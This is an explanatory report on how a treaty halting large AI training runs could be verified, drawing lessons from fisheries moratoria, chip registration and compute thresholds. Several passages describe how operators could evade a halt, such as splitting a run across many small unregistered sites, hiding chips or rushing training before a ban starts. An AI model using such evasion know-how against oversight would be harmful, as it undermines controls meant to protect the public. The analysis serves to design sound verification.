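# How to verify a halt on large AI training runs, with lessons from fisheries enforcement

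## What a training halt is, and why fisheries are a useful comparison

A halt on large AI training runs is an agreed ban on training AI models with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such bans, usually as treaties between states, because they fear that far more capable systems could escape human control or give dangerous powers to whoever holds them. Such a treaty is of little use unless each party can confirm that the others are complying, and no inspectorate has yet had to do this for computation. Fisheries regulators have spent decades on a problem with some of the same features. They enforce bans against thousands of privately owned vessels, spread over a huge area, whose crews can break the rules while appearing to do ordinary work.

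### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a file of numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them until the model is useful. The computers feed the model a batch of text or other data, measure the error in its predictions, calculate how a slight change in each parameter would have reduced that error, make those changes, and move on to the next batch. Developers repeat this cycle an enormous number of times. They then usually train the resulting general-purpose model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions or works through hard problems. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

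Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the obvious way to state the size of a run is to count the operations. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A developer can estimate the total before starting, because by a common rule of thumb each parameter costs about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

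total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments care about what the model can do, and the FLOP count is only a stand-in for that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favors a halt, accepts this in its *Summary* of verification methods, which treats training computation as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

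AI chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at its peak. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 percent of the peak, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand would need a little under ten months, and a hundred thousand about a month. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so developers pack them close together and join them with very fast links. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that ten thousand H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of ten thousand H100s) draw about 10 megawatts around the clock.

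These physical demands explain why nearly every plan for a halt focuses on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons. Frontier AI needs computing power, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are big enough to detect. Chips are "excludable", meaning a government can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms can be copied with almost no effort. The capacity of chips is easy to quantify. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The first reason is the most likely to weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. A limit that catches every dangerous run today may therefore miss some later.

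### What a halt would forbid and what it would leave legal

A halt forbids training runs above a compute threshold, no matter who runs them or where the chips are. Training below the threshold stays legal, and so does inference. A hospital or a search company could keep using the models it already has, and the data centers that run those models could keep operating. The right threshold is disputed, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

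This definition leaves out inference for practical reasons, which limits what a halt can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference, all of which governments might want. If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on training comes too late for that model, and only the other two powers would help. A training halt therefore guards against systems that haven't been built yet.

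Published plans differ in what they would stop. *A Narrow Path* combines licenses tied to computing thresholds with a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence for two decades. *Keep the Future Human* would enforce limits through features of the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage one another's most destabilizing projects. Barnett and colleagues propose ending the production of new AI chips altogether. Rivals could check this relatively easily, since they would only have to watch a few dozen advanced factories. But the ban would not remove chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and if each one matched an H100, one chip in a thousand would be enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months.

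A halt has to deal with chips that people already own and may lawfully use. MIRI points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. Owning the chips therefore doesn't show that someone is breaking the halt, and an owner who claims to be doing only inference may be lying, so the verifier has to establish what the chips are doing.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No halt is in force. The closest thing in public debate is the call for "pacing", which would slow the growth of AI capabilities without capping the size of a run. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up. Leaders of other AI companies joined the call, and nearly 1,400 employees signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. In *What Would Need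 to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe how much was still missing. The companies had not agreed whether to measure capabilities, computing power or the division of resources between old and new models. Singer called the science of verification "nascent". President Trump had shown no interest, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering.

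Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes principles for legislation. According to an outline by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The United States has a voluntary accord, which six companies signed with Trump at the end of September and which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the White House published dates for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are to follow by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs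 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted on December 6 that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments limits the size of a training run or lets foreign inspectors into a data center.

Even less is in place between Washington and Beijing. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), and Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account contained one line on keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls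 for safety cooperation*, 2026). The one concrete understanding was that military AI should not launch major strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government has published terms for verifying anything, and for now neither is seeking a halt. Singer thinks China's position could change if its own companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their models.

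### How states police fishing

Authority over a fishing vessel depends on where it is and which country registered it. On the high seas, the law of the country of registration, called the flag state, governs the ship. Within 200 nautical miles of land, the coastal state decides who may fish and on what terms. When the vessel comes in to unload or refuel, the port state may inspect it or turn it away, wherever it is registered. Regional fisheries bodies, made up of states, set rules for a particular sea area or species but rely mostly on their members to enforce them.

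The weak point in fisheries enforcement is that an owner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another that does little checking, known as a flag of convenience. Other states can do little about this far from shore, because they generally need the flag state's consent to board, given either directly or through a treaty. Canada's seizure of the Spanish trawler *Estai* on the high seas in 1995 led to an international dispute.

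Regulators reconstruct what a vessel did from several records. The captain keeps a logbook of catches and positions. On some vessels, an independent observer sails with the crew and keeps a separate record. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) sends the ship's position to the government that licensed it, which usually keeps the data confidential. The automatic identification system (AIS), designed to prevent collisions, broadcasts the ship's identity and position by radio to anyone with a receiver. A crew can switch AIS off (disabling) or make it transmit a false position (spoofing).

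No single record is reliable, so enforcement relies largely on comparing them. Satellite images can reveal ships that have switched off their AIS transponders, and software can pick out likely fishing from a vessel's speed and course, as the environmental news site Mongabay describes, though satellites may miss small wooden boats. Palau, a Pacific island state with vast waters and a small budget, has analysts flag suspicious tracks remotely and compare them with permits, and it carries out most physical inspections in port. In the mid-2010s, Indonesia used its vessel monitoring system (VMS) to find foreign vessels in closed areas, prosecuted a handful of prominent cases and publicly sank seized boats. Illegal fishing reportedly fell in several regions. Mongabay plausibly credits the perception that violators would get caught, but Indonesia took several measures at once, and the account offers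 no way to separate their effects.

Fisheries law also supplies several outright bans, or moratoria, that resemble a training halt more closely than catch limits do.

| Moratorium | What it bans | In force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large high-seas driftnets | Fishing on the high seas with very long drifting nets | Since the end of 1992, under a UN General Assembly resolution of 1991 | Flag states, with patrols by several North Pacific countries |
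| Commercial whaling | Hunting whales for commercial purposes | Since the 1985–86 season, under a 1982 vote of the International Whaling Commission | Member governments, which report to the Commission |
| Chile's September hake ban | Catching and selling common hake in its spawning season | Every September | Chile's national fisheries service |
| Central Arctic Ocean agreement | Commercial fishing on the high seas around the North Pole | Since June 2021, for an initial 16 years; signed in 2018 | Each party, for its own vessels |

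Chile is the easy case because one regulator has power over both boats and markets, and economists were able to run a randomized trial of inspection schedules there. The other three bans depend mainly on flag states, which can themselves be violators. Between 1948 and 1973, under the catch limits that preceded the whaling moratorium, the Soviet Union killed at least 180,000 more whales than it reported. *Promoting Strong Arctic Governance and Ensuring an Aspirational Marine Resources Treaty's Effectiveness*, a law-review article by Sakati on Arctic fishing, gives this figure. The case is a useful precedent for anyone who expects governments to cheat on a halt, because the state itself made false reports for 25 years.

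The Arctic agreement comes closest to a halt in its purpose. Its parties, including the United States, Russia and China, have agreed to keep an industry from starting until they have studied the waters and written rules based on the science. Sakati considers this exceptional given the hostility between the parties, but also finds that the agreement lacks strong means of enforcement and is open to free riding by countries that never joined.

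In the neighboring Bering Sea, governments acted too late to save a fishery. In 1989 fleets from several countries took 1.5 million tons of pollock from a patch of high seas between Russian and American waters, and by 1992 the fishery had collapsed. The governments signed a convention in 1994 and have kept a complete moratorium ever since, but yearly surveys have found no sign of recovery. Both this ban and the Arctic one have been easy to keep, because no fleet was fishing in the Arctic and few fish were left in the Bering Sea. AI developers are in the position of the pollock fleets in 1989, with their business at its height, so good compliance in the Arctic is weak evidence that they would comply with a halt.

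### What fisheries add to the nuclear model

People who write about verifying AI agreements usually draw on nuclear arms control. MIRI, for example, suggests that inspectors might visit data centers under an arrangement like START, the treaty that let American and Russian inspectors count each other's strategic weapons. Several tools that recur in the proposals also come from arms control, such as tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects). One strength of the nuclear comparison is that nuclear inspectors have long experience of working inside the secret facilities of a hostile state, while fisheries officers have almost none.

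But nuclear inspectors look for a material that gives off radiation, that few organizations may lawfully hold, and that governments license closely. AI chips are commercial goods that companies buy by the thousand, resell, and rent to customers in other countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could escape some kinds of tracking by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Shipowners can avoid rules in much the same way, by registering a vessel under another country's flag.

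Most operators in both fishing and AI training are private and work for profit, so they weigh the gain from a violation against the chance of a penalty. A trawler can drag the same net at the same speed inside or outside a closed area, and a data center looks the same from the road whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Regulation is stronger in some countries than in others, and operators who mean to cheat will look for the weakest regulator. Ships and chips both move, although chips mostly do so before they are installed, while ships move throughout their working lives.

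In some respects, an AI inspector has an easier job than a fisheries inspector. Fish live in every ocean, a wooden boat can catch them, and any number of yards can build a fishing boat. Production of advanced chips, by contrast, depends on a handful of firms. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips are also expensive, and large numbers of them need a power supply and cooling plant that are hard to disguise.

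Once a violation has taken place, however, the fisheries regulator has the advantage. A fish stock can recover if most boats obey, so the regulator may succeed despite some cheating. A single forbidden training run produces a model file that its owner can copy without limit and send abroad over the internet. A halt could therefore fail even with a compliance rate that would be high enough to protect a fish stock.

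### The verifier's three jobs

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. From this they derive three jobs for the verifier. It has to watch the chips it knows about so that nobody uses them for a forbidden run, make sure that newly made chips go into monitored facilities and are not diverted on the way from the factory, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

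The jobs depend on one another. If no new chip can escape, the verifier has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins; otherwise it has to keep searching. Neglecting the search would undermine the other jobs, because inspectors would see only what the owners chose to show them.

Two of the jobs have a crude fallback if subtler methods fail. The authorities can cut power to a building if inspectors cannot tell what the known chips inside are doing, and they can stop the chip factories if inspectors cannot follow new chips. Hidden chips have no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a site without knowing where it is, and smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless find that the eight proposals they reviewed concentrate on known chips and give less attention to new and hidden ones.

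Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a full set of controls would be technically sufficient for known and new chips, but this deserves some caution because nobody has run such a system. Barnett and colleagues rate the monitoring features that engineers would build into the chips at a low level of readiness, without even working prototypes. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out of their analysis legal and commercial resistance, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after an inspector discovers a violation.

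Fisheries officers have long dealt with most of these, but their experience is uneven across the three jobs. They have monitored licensed vessels for decades with logbooks, observers and trackers, and they have recently become much better at spotting ships whose crews are trying to hide. They have very little experience controlling the supply of new vessels, which is the nearest equivalent to controlling the supply of new chips.

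## Writing a prohibition that can be checked

An inspector can enforce a rule only if it refers to something observable or measurable. A ban on "dangerous AI" fails this test because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A ban on training runs above a stated number of operations is more practical, since an inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. The drafters still have to decide what counts as one run, which groups of chips to register, who may grant exceptions and when the ban begins. Fisheries regulators have had trouble with their own versions of all four questions.

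### Limits on runs and limits on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit both the size of training runs and the number of chips anyone may keep outside a monitored site.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
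|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those ceilings | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping a group of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

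Before a run in the monitored band, the operator must hand over its code, open its data to review and estimate the run's total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods from an approved list.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By then, 50 to 100 models had passed the limit, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using those models, and propose to restrict only further training.

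Some of the definitions prevent arguments that an operator might raise. A training run means any process that optimizes a model's parameters, whatever the operator calls it. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, so the draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total. Because there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, registration depends on the combined capacity of a group of chips. The wording is weaker on successive runs, because the limits apply to a single run and the definitions leave open whether several runs on the same model count together.

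Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and other proposals would allow larger training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. The highest limit Koopmanschap and Barten found was 10²⁷ FLOP.

### How long a forbidden run would take

The limit on chips controls how quickly someone could break the limit on training. The time a run needs is

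time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 990 trillion × share of peak speed)

At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They need 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation for larger groups and higher ceilings gives these times:

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
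| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, because they assume that the chips run at 50 percent of peak speed and use a less precise number format that doubles an H100's speed. Under either set of assumptions, other countries would have years to discover the run. With 1,000 chips, an operator could start and finish between two monthly inspections. With 10,000, the run would take about three days, and inspectors would need continuous monitoring to catch it in progress.

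A higher ceiling on training would allow a proportionally higher limit on chips. To keep the run time at five years, registration could begin at about 160 H100-equivalents under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, and at about 16,000 under a ceiling of 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would therefore be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴, but it would permit runs a thousand times as large. Scher and colleagues accept the harder search because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the ceiling too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

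The same chip limit gives less protection against further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s would reach the 10²³ limit in six months, or in about ten weeks under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. They mention that the chip limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double these times but also bring more small owners under the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the present chip limit by accident.

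### The gap in the registration rule

The original draft required registration for more than 16 H100-equivalents that were in one place, joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or working together on a job over any network. Inspectors can see where chips are and measure the speed of a link, but they cannot tell by looking at one small site whether it is working with others elsewhere.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how an operator could in principle spread a large forbidden run over many small linked sites, each below the registration limit. The draft already made this illegal, but an inspector who found one site would have had little proof, because its owner could deny any connection to the others.

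The solution was to add memory to the definition. Owners now have to register a group of chips if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than they do (1,280 gigabytes). An inspector can apply this test from the chips' specifications, without knowing what they are running. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run of this kind and requires five times as many sites. Such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might reveal it.

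MIRI's view that the loophole is closed seems too strong. The estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. They show that evasion becomes more expensive and easier to notice, but remains possible. MIRI itself relies on further safeguards, including whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

### Driftnets and the problem of relabeling

The UN driftnet moratorium went through a similar repair. In 1989 more than a thousand vessels were using large driftnets on the high seas, some of the nets at least 48 kilometers long. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989) recommended moratoria on the method, which it described as fishing with "a net or a combination of nets" that floats and weights hold roughly upright, and that catches fish by drifting. This wording describes how the net works, so it applies whatever the owner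 calls the net. Including combinations of nets also prevents a crew from passing off one long net as several short ones. A training ban needs an equivalent phrase, so that all runs on one model count toward a single total.

The resolution also had a weakness, because it did not say how long a driftnet had to be to count as "large-scale." It left out small-scale driftnet fishing in coastal waters, on which many people in developing countries depended. The European Union and the Indian Ocean's regional fisheries body both later set the limit at 2.5 kilometers.

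The EU went further and from January 2002 banned driftnets of any length for certain species, including bluefin tuna and swordfish. About 80 French boats kept catching these fish in the Mediterranean with a net called the *thonaille*. French authorities said it was not a driftnet. The European Commission disagreed and considered it irrelevant that a floating anchor could steady the net, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Justice delivers judgment on thonaille*.

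France could dispute what the ban covered because the earlier regulations did not define a driftnet, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 809/2007* (2007) acknowledged. The Council added a definition in June 2007, a day after the Commission took France to court. The definition expressly includes nets with devices that stabilize them or limit their drift. In March 2009, seven years into the ban, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against France, as Agence Europe's *France is found guilty of failing to ban gillnets* (2009) reported.

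Italian crews gave their nets other names. Oceana, a campaign group, describes the *ferrettara*, a driftnet with smaller mesh that could still catch tuna and swordfish, as a loophole Italy created to get around the EU rules. In 2015 another group, The Black Fish, reported that crews had attached metal rings to illegal driftnets and were presenting them as surrounding nets, a legal type for smaller fish. The group pointed out that the mesh was far too large for such fish, but also that international rules defined surrounding nets vaguely (Dive Against Debris carried its account).

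Campaigners have an interest in finding violations, but the European Commission took the problem seriously enough to propose a much blunter rule in 2014. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016), an annual report to the US Congress, the Commission wanted to forbid EU vessels to carry any driftnet, so that crews could no longer fish with one and declare that the catch came from other gear. The Commission estimated that the ban would affect 887 small boats in seven countries. Members of the European Parliament's fisheries committee called for its outright rejection, and the Commission dropped the plan in November 2015.

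A ban on possession is easier to check than a ban on use, because an officer can find a banned net while the boat is in port. Chip registration works the same way. Under the draft treaty, an undeclared group of 17 H100s is a violation even if nobody can establish what it was computing. But a possession rule also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The Commission's proposal failed because of that burden, which grows as the limit is lowered.

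Sightings of driftnet vessels are an ambiguous measure of illegal fishing. Patrols in the North Pacific counted 18 in 2005, 98 in 2006 and 47 in 2007, and no more than three in any year from 2009 to 2016. The National Marine Fisheries Service considers the moratorium generally successful and thinks driftnet fishing is probably in decline, but it is unsure whether the peak reflected more illegal fishing or better searching. Patrols had concentrated on the summer until autumn 2005, when Japan sent one to the far northwest of the area and reported 11 of the year's 18 sightings. Crews may therefore have been fishing there unseen every autumn. Low figures from an AI inspectorate would be just as ambiguous unless it also published where and how hard it had looked.

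An exact limit doesn't help if nobody measures compliance. In 2009 the Indian Ocean body banned nets longer than 2.5 kilometers on the high seas. The same year, Iran told the body that 752 Iranian driftnet vessels were working outside Iranian waters. The body planned to assess the ban in 2012, postponed the assessment to 2013, and still had not done it in 2014 for lack of money. Meanwhile, Pakistani boats routinely set nets of 10 to 12 kilometers.

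### Who decides on exceptions

A clear definition can still fail if the country that wants an exemption also decides when it applies. The whaling convention of 1946 lets each government permit its nationals to kill as many whales for scientific research as it thinks fit. Japan began a research program in the Antarctic in 1987, just as the moratorium ended its commercial hunt there, and the meat went on sale. Over 18 years the program killed more than 6,700 minke whales. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to take 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and about 850 minke whales a year.

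Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside the exemption. The judges accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, without defining the term. They asked whether the program's design and methods were reasonable for its stated aims, and held that the government's own opinion could not settle the question. Japan had not justified its sample sizes, and the actual catches differed greatly from them. In seven seasons the fleet killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in 2012–13 it took only 103 minke whales.

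The Court's test was good, but it came 27 years after the first permits. Japan then started a new program with a smaller quota, and in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A court this slow would be no use against a training run that takes a month.

The draft treaty avoids the worst of these faults. Its technical body, rather than the country concerned, would authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and similar uses, and the United States and China could each veto them. Some of these runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. But for uses outside the listed examples, the head of the technical body need only deem the activity safe. The whaling judgment suggests a stricter permit that fixes the purpose, the data and the total FLOP in advance. Inspectors could then check the run against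 the permit while it was under way.

### Why a fixed number weakens

Better algorithms will erode even a well-drafted ceiling, and possibly fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a run at a ceiling of T would after *t* years be worth as much as a run of

T × 3ᵗ

at the start. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁶ after a little over four years. To give the same protection, the chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about one in two and a half years. Eventually the inspectorate would have to watch consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it could be done. The decline may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about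 sevenfold by itself.

More and faster chips add to the problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers and finds that as computing capacity grows, a country that secretly resumes work catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for any halt that lets chip production continue.

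The obvious remedy is to keep revising the threshold. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel track how models score on a broad set of ability tests and adjust the ceiling whenever a model reaches a known score with less computation than any before it. They add that such tests are still imprecise and would need a large safety margin. Monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would supply some of the evidence, because inspectors would see how capable these medium-sized runs were becoming.

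Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, though such research is far harder to check than a training run. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 possible verification methods, from interviews with researchers to automated review of their code. It cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half the innovations behind two leading models on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

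Inspectors have other advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and most would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Inspectors could also review the training code at registered sites for unfamiliar methods, which would keep secret discoveries from being used on the largest clusters.

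Scher considers secret data centers the hardest part of the problem, and one that gets harder as AI systems learn to do the research themselves, because a violator would then need chips but few people who might inform on the project. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research. A research ban might slow the erosion of the ceiling, but relying on it to stop the erosion would be very risky, and a treaty would still need a quick way to lower its thresholds.

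### The rush before a ban begins

Negotiators also have to choose a start date, and any advance notice gives people a reason to hurry before the ban begins. McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, measured this effect in the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California. Kiribati closed the area to commercial fishing on January 1, 2015. The earliest public mention of a full closure that the researchers found was in September 2013, sixteen months earlier.

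McDermott and colleagues used satellite-based estimates of daily fishing hours to compare the Phoenix Islands with the waters around Kiribati's two other island groups, where much the same tuna fleets work. Until August 2013, fishing in the two places followed nearly identical trends. It then surged in the Phoenix Islands, by 130 percent relative to the comparison area, and dropped almost to zero once the ban took effect. The extra fishing equaled all the fishing the ban prevented in its first year and a half. The researchers could not observe what the captains expected, but the timing and the comparison make anticipation of the ban the most likely explanation. They advise governments to spend less time designing such closures.

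Boats do not always rush to fish an area before it closes. In the autumn of 2016, between the announcement and the closure of a marine monument off the northeastern United States, tuna boats appeared inside the planned area, where none had fished in that season in the previous two years. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* shows that activity rose just as much in the waters outside, where fishing happened to be good. Boats had only two months' notice of the monument's closure, compared with sixteen months in the Phoenix Islands.

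A rush before a training halt would do more lasting harm, because a model trained in the final weeks would still exist afterwards. Under the draft treaty, the ban on large runs applies from the first day, but countries have 120 days to hand in a register of their chips. In that time 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, 400 times the ceiling. Such runs would also remain legal during the months or years of negotiation before the treaty took effect.

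The driftnet resolutions suggest a partial remedy. In 1989 the General Assembly called for an immediate end to any expansion of large-scale driftnet fishing on most of the high seas. In 1991 it called for reductions from January 1992 and a complete moratorium by the end of that year. Negotiators of a halt could likewise agree to freeze the size of training runs when talks open.

They could also register the largest sites first. Scher and colleagues discuss a timetable in which countries declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30, but warn that this would give owners of smaller groups of chips more time to hide them. The draft forbids splitting up or concealing a group of chips to avoid registration, but inspectors could prove a violation only if they had a record of who held the chips beforehand.

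## Registering chips and their real owners

A full register would list every group of chips above the limit, the site that houses it, the company that operates it and its beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately controls the chips and profits from them. The beneficial owner is the hardest to identify, because several companies may stand between that owner and the buyer named on the purchase order. Fisheries regulators have had the same problem for decades with ships that one country removed from its register and that returned under another flag.

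### How much computing capacity has a known owner

No public list of the world's AI chips exists. The closest substitute is *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI that estimates total chip sales and divides them among buyers. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI's work, the organization traced 15.7 million to an owning company. About 1.1 million of the rest went to Chinese buyers, whom the dataset treats as one group. Smaller companies and unidentified owners hold the other 3.4 million.

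These figures almost certainly measure computing capacity, not the number of chips. The total matches the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for all sales up to the end of 2025, and many newer chips count for more than one H100. For example, Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's custom chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. That is about a tenth of the capacity the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

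More recent evidence on the world total is indirect. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 60 very large data centers were running or under construction, with a capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the AI computing deployed worldwide. That would put the world total near 44 million, more than twice the sales figure for December. The estimate is rough because some of those sites were unfinished, but the total has clearly grown. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the doubling time for newly added capacity at nine months, so a register that owners updated only once a year would be badly out of date.

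Epoch AI's figure for "traced" chips is an estimate based on chip sellers' reported revenue, company statements, analysts' estimates and press coverage, not a physical count. The dataset gives no locations, and Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. For instance, it credits the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis to the AI company xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Sellers also book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers for someone else. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the other 4 million were in warehouses, in transit or waiting for power.

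Estimates of this kind are too coarse to catch a violator. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, is one of the easiest owners to assess because it has published its chip count and power capacity. Epoch AI still gives a range of 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents for it. That range spans 55,000 H100-equivalents, and 1,000 H100s are enough for a forbidden run, so only a count of actual chips would be precise enough.

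Counting the largest owners' chips should be quick. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Counting the rest would be most of the work. About a quarter of all Nvidia capacity belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list by name, including dozens of small cloud firms and a group of state-backed projects outside the United States. Epoch AI expects that these owners also hold most of the chips that smugglers have diverted to China.

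### How a ship changes its flag

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets any state give its nationality to ships, and in return requires the state to make them follow safety rules and international regulations. States that offer flags of convenience register ships but neglect to enforce these rules, which lowers owners' costs. The registry earns fees and annual taxes from a ship that may never visit the country, and strict policing would cost money and drive customers away. If the state hasn't joined the regional fisheries body for the waters where the ship fishes, that body's rules don't bind the ship, and the body's members can do little except apply diplomatic pressure. If that pressure leads the registry to strike the ship off, the owner registers it somewhere else.

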